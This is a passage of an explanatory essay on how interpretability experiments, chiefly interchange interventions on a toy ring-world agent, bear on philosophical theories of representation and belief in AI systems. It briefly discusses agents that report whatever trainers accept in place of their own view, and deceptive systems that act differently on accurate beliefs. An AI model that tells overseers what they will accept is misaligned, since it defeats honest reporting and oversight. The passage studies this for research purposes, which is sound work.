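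Giving the agent a reason to distrust the signal would be more informative. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weather reporter that learns its wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If it is capable enough, it stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from past conditions and its other measurements. Engineers could similarly give the ring agent a memory and let it walk into the door and discover that it is shut. If the aligned part then changes to the pattern for "shut" while the signal still shows "open", the part isn't just a record of the signal. If the part keeps the pattern for "open" but the agent goes left anyway, the agent's estimate of whether the door is open is probably somewhere else in the network.

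Asking the agent whether the door is open would be simpler, but its answer could be similarly ambiguous. Suppose its trainers judge its answers by looking at the signal. An agent that reports its own view of the door and one that reports whatever the trainers would accept will give the same answers until the signal fails. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

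### A passage that the agent treats as shut

In a second variation, the signal works, but the agent treats the open passage between D and E as shut. If its goal is D and the door between A and B is open, it goes right and takes three steps, although going left would take two.

This choice alone doesn't show that the agent treats the passage as shut, because it might just dislike being in room E. A researcher could test this by starting the agent in E with goal D. It should step straight into D if it only dislikes the room, but take the four-step route through A, B and C if it treats the passage as shut.

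The agent might also know that the passage is open but prefer to avoid it. To rule this out, the researcher can offer a goal with two alternatives, as in the method for recovering a world model:

- Turn left now, then try the passage once and fail to get through.
- Turn right now, then try the passage once and get through.

An agent that treats the passage as shut turns left, while one that knows it is open turns right if it cares more about achieving the goal than about avoiding the passage.

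Checking whether the agent reaches rooms would not reveal the mistake. The goal "eventually reach D" has no deadline, so an agent that takes the long way round still achieves it every time. The agent fails only at goals that depend on the passage itself, such as the choice above.

Interchange interventions can't swap the passage's state, because the agent treats the passage as shut in every run, but they can swap a quantity that depends on it. Suppose the agent compares route lengths. Its network should then represent the leftward route from A to D as infinitely long, instead of the 2 steps it would take if the passage were open, and the leftward route from A to E as 1 step. If an experimenter copies the 1 into the run with goal D, the agent should go left, because 1 step is shorter than the 3 it takes to go right.

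A part that stores only the chosen move would also pass this test, since the agent goes left to reach E. So the experimenter needs a second swap, with a run from C to E as the source. The agent goes left there too, but by its own count the route takes three steps. If that 3 is copied into a run from A to B, the agent should still go right, because B is only one step away in that direction.

If both swaps succeed, the agent's choice probably depends on a stored route length, and the length for D is wrong. The cause could be a counting error that affects only this route. If the agent instead has a general picture of the ring in which the passage is shut, the same mistake should affect every route through the passage, including the one from C to E.

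The two variations need evidence of three kinds:

| Evidence | Faulty door signal | Open passage treated as shut |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | With goal B, the agent walks into the shut door | With goal D, the agent takes three steps right instead of two left |
| Internals | The aligned part holds "open", and copying it into other runs can make the agent go right | Copying in a shorter leftward route makes the agent go left |
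| Knowledge of the environment | The door is shut | The passage is open |

We can tell that the agent is wrong only if we know its environment. If someone locked the passage overnight, the agent's choices and internal states could stay the same the next day, but its picture of the ring would become correct.

### Causal role and connections to the world

Functionalists about content hold that what a part of a system represents depends on its causal role. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a natural version of this view, in which a part of the network inherits its content from the high-level variable it implements. On this view, two activations in the hand-built matching network represent whether the second pair matches, because they depend on that pair and the later layers use them for the comparison.

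The best argument for this view is that the causal role accounts for everything the part does. Swaps show which inputs produce each pattern and how each pattern affects the agent's moves. Any further fact about content that made no difference to these would not help explain the agent's behavior.

However, Geiger, Harding and Icard simplify the problem by assuming that inputs and outputs already have content. With the faulty signal, the content of an input is in dispute, because it could mean "the signal shows open" or "the door is open". They also don't commit to the stronger claim that causal role is all there is to content.

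On the rival view, content also depends on something outside the network, such as its history or what makes it successful. Suppose an engineer copies the ring agent's network into a boat that travels among five islands, where the same input indicates whether a drawbridge is up. Every swap has the same result as before, but the aligned part now has nothing to do with a door. So what happens inside the network can't be enough to make the part about a door.

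Harding discusses one such theory, by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Roughly, a part represents a property if its correlation with that property helps explain how the system performs a task that learning or selection has shaped it to perform. Training rewarded the ring agent for reaching rooms, and following the signal helped only because the signal matched the door, so on this theory the part represents the door. When the signal fails, the part misrepresents the door, which explains why the agent walks into it.

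Functionalists can reply that a part's causal role includes causes and effects outside the network. The part then has a different role in the boat, because a drawbridge affects it instead of a door. This answers the objection, but swaps inside the network then can't reveal the whole role, so a researcher must also find out what the input is connected to.

Theories that appeal to facts outside the network can also give different verdicts on the faulty signal. Harding notes that under some of them, a case isn't misrepresentation if the system works properly and the environment has merely become "uncooperative". *Use and usability* (2026) points out that the line between representation and misrepresentation can also shift over time, when a system puts an old representation to a new use. If engineers retrained the ring agent to report what the signal shows, the pattern for "open" would be correct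 even when the door was shut.

### From representation to belief

*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to show that not every representation is a belief. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, but someone who only imagines it isn't. A false belief is defective, whatever its other benefits.

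They argue that a language model might therefore contain a world model without having beliefs. If it is trained only to predict text, its internal states do what they are supposed to do when they improve its predictions, and a simple but false world model might improve them more than a true one. They think further training could change this, because if human feedback rewards truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the internal states are for.

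By the same reasoning, if training rewarded the ring agent only for arriving, treating the passage as shut didn't reduce its reward, and the state that leads it to do so isn't defective merely because it is false. Penalizing extra steps would favor a more accurate state, but only as a means to shorter routes, so the state still wouldn't be a belief by the standard of Hofweber and colleagues.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the inference from what a system's training rewards to how the system works. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, they point out, yet humans track the truth about many things. They propose judging a representation by how well it meets four requirements:

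- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it avoids contradictions and doesn't depend on how someone words a claim.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the system relies on it in a way appropriate to a belief.

Meeting one requirement isn't enough to show what an agent believes. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to tell whether a language model represents a statement as true. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts but only 40–60% accurate on statements with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had probably detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

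In the ring, successful swaps are evidence of use, and also of uniformity if they work for every goal and starting room. To check coherence, a researcher has to compare different parts of the network. For example, an agent that stores the passage as shut shouldn't also store a two-step route through it. To check accuracy, the researcher has to compare what the agent stores with the actual doors and passages. An agent can still have beliefs if one of its states is false, and that state is easier to recognize as a false belief if the agent is right about the rest of the ring.

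Testing whether an agent uses a belief is harder in general than it is in the ring. How an agent acts on a belief depends on its goals. A truthful system and a deceptive one would both benefit from accurate beliefs but act on them differently. In the ring, the researcher sets the goal and can predict the move that should follow from each belief.

Some theories of belief don't require an internal representation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) contrasts representationalists, who require an internal state with the right content and causal powers, with dispositionalists, who require only the right tendencies in behavior and thought. If an agent looked up every move in a table but consistently acted as if the passage were shut, a dispositionalist might say that it believes the passage is shut, even if every swap failed. A representationalist would disagree, because no state in the network stands for the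 passage. The paper also notes that functionalism can't settle whether an AI system has beliefs until someone specifies the role that a belief must play.
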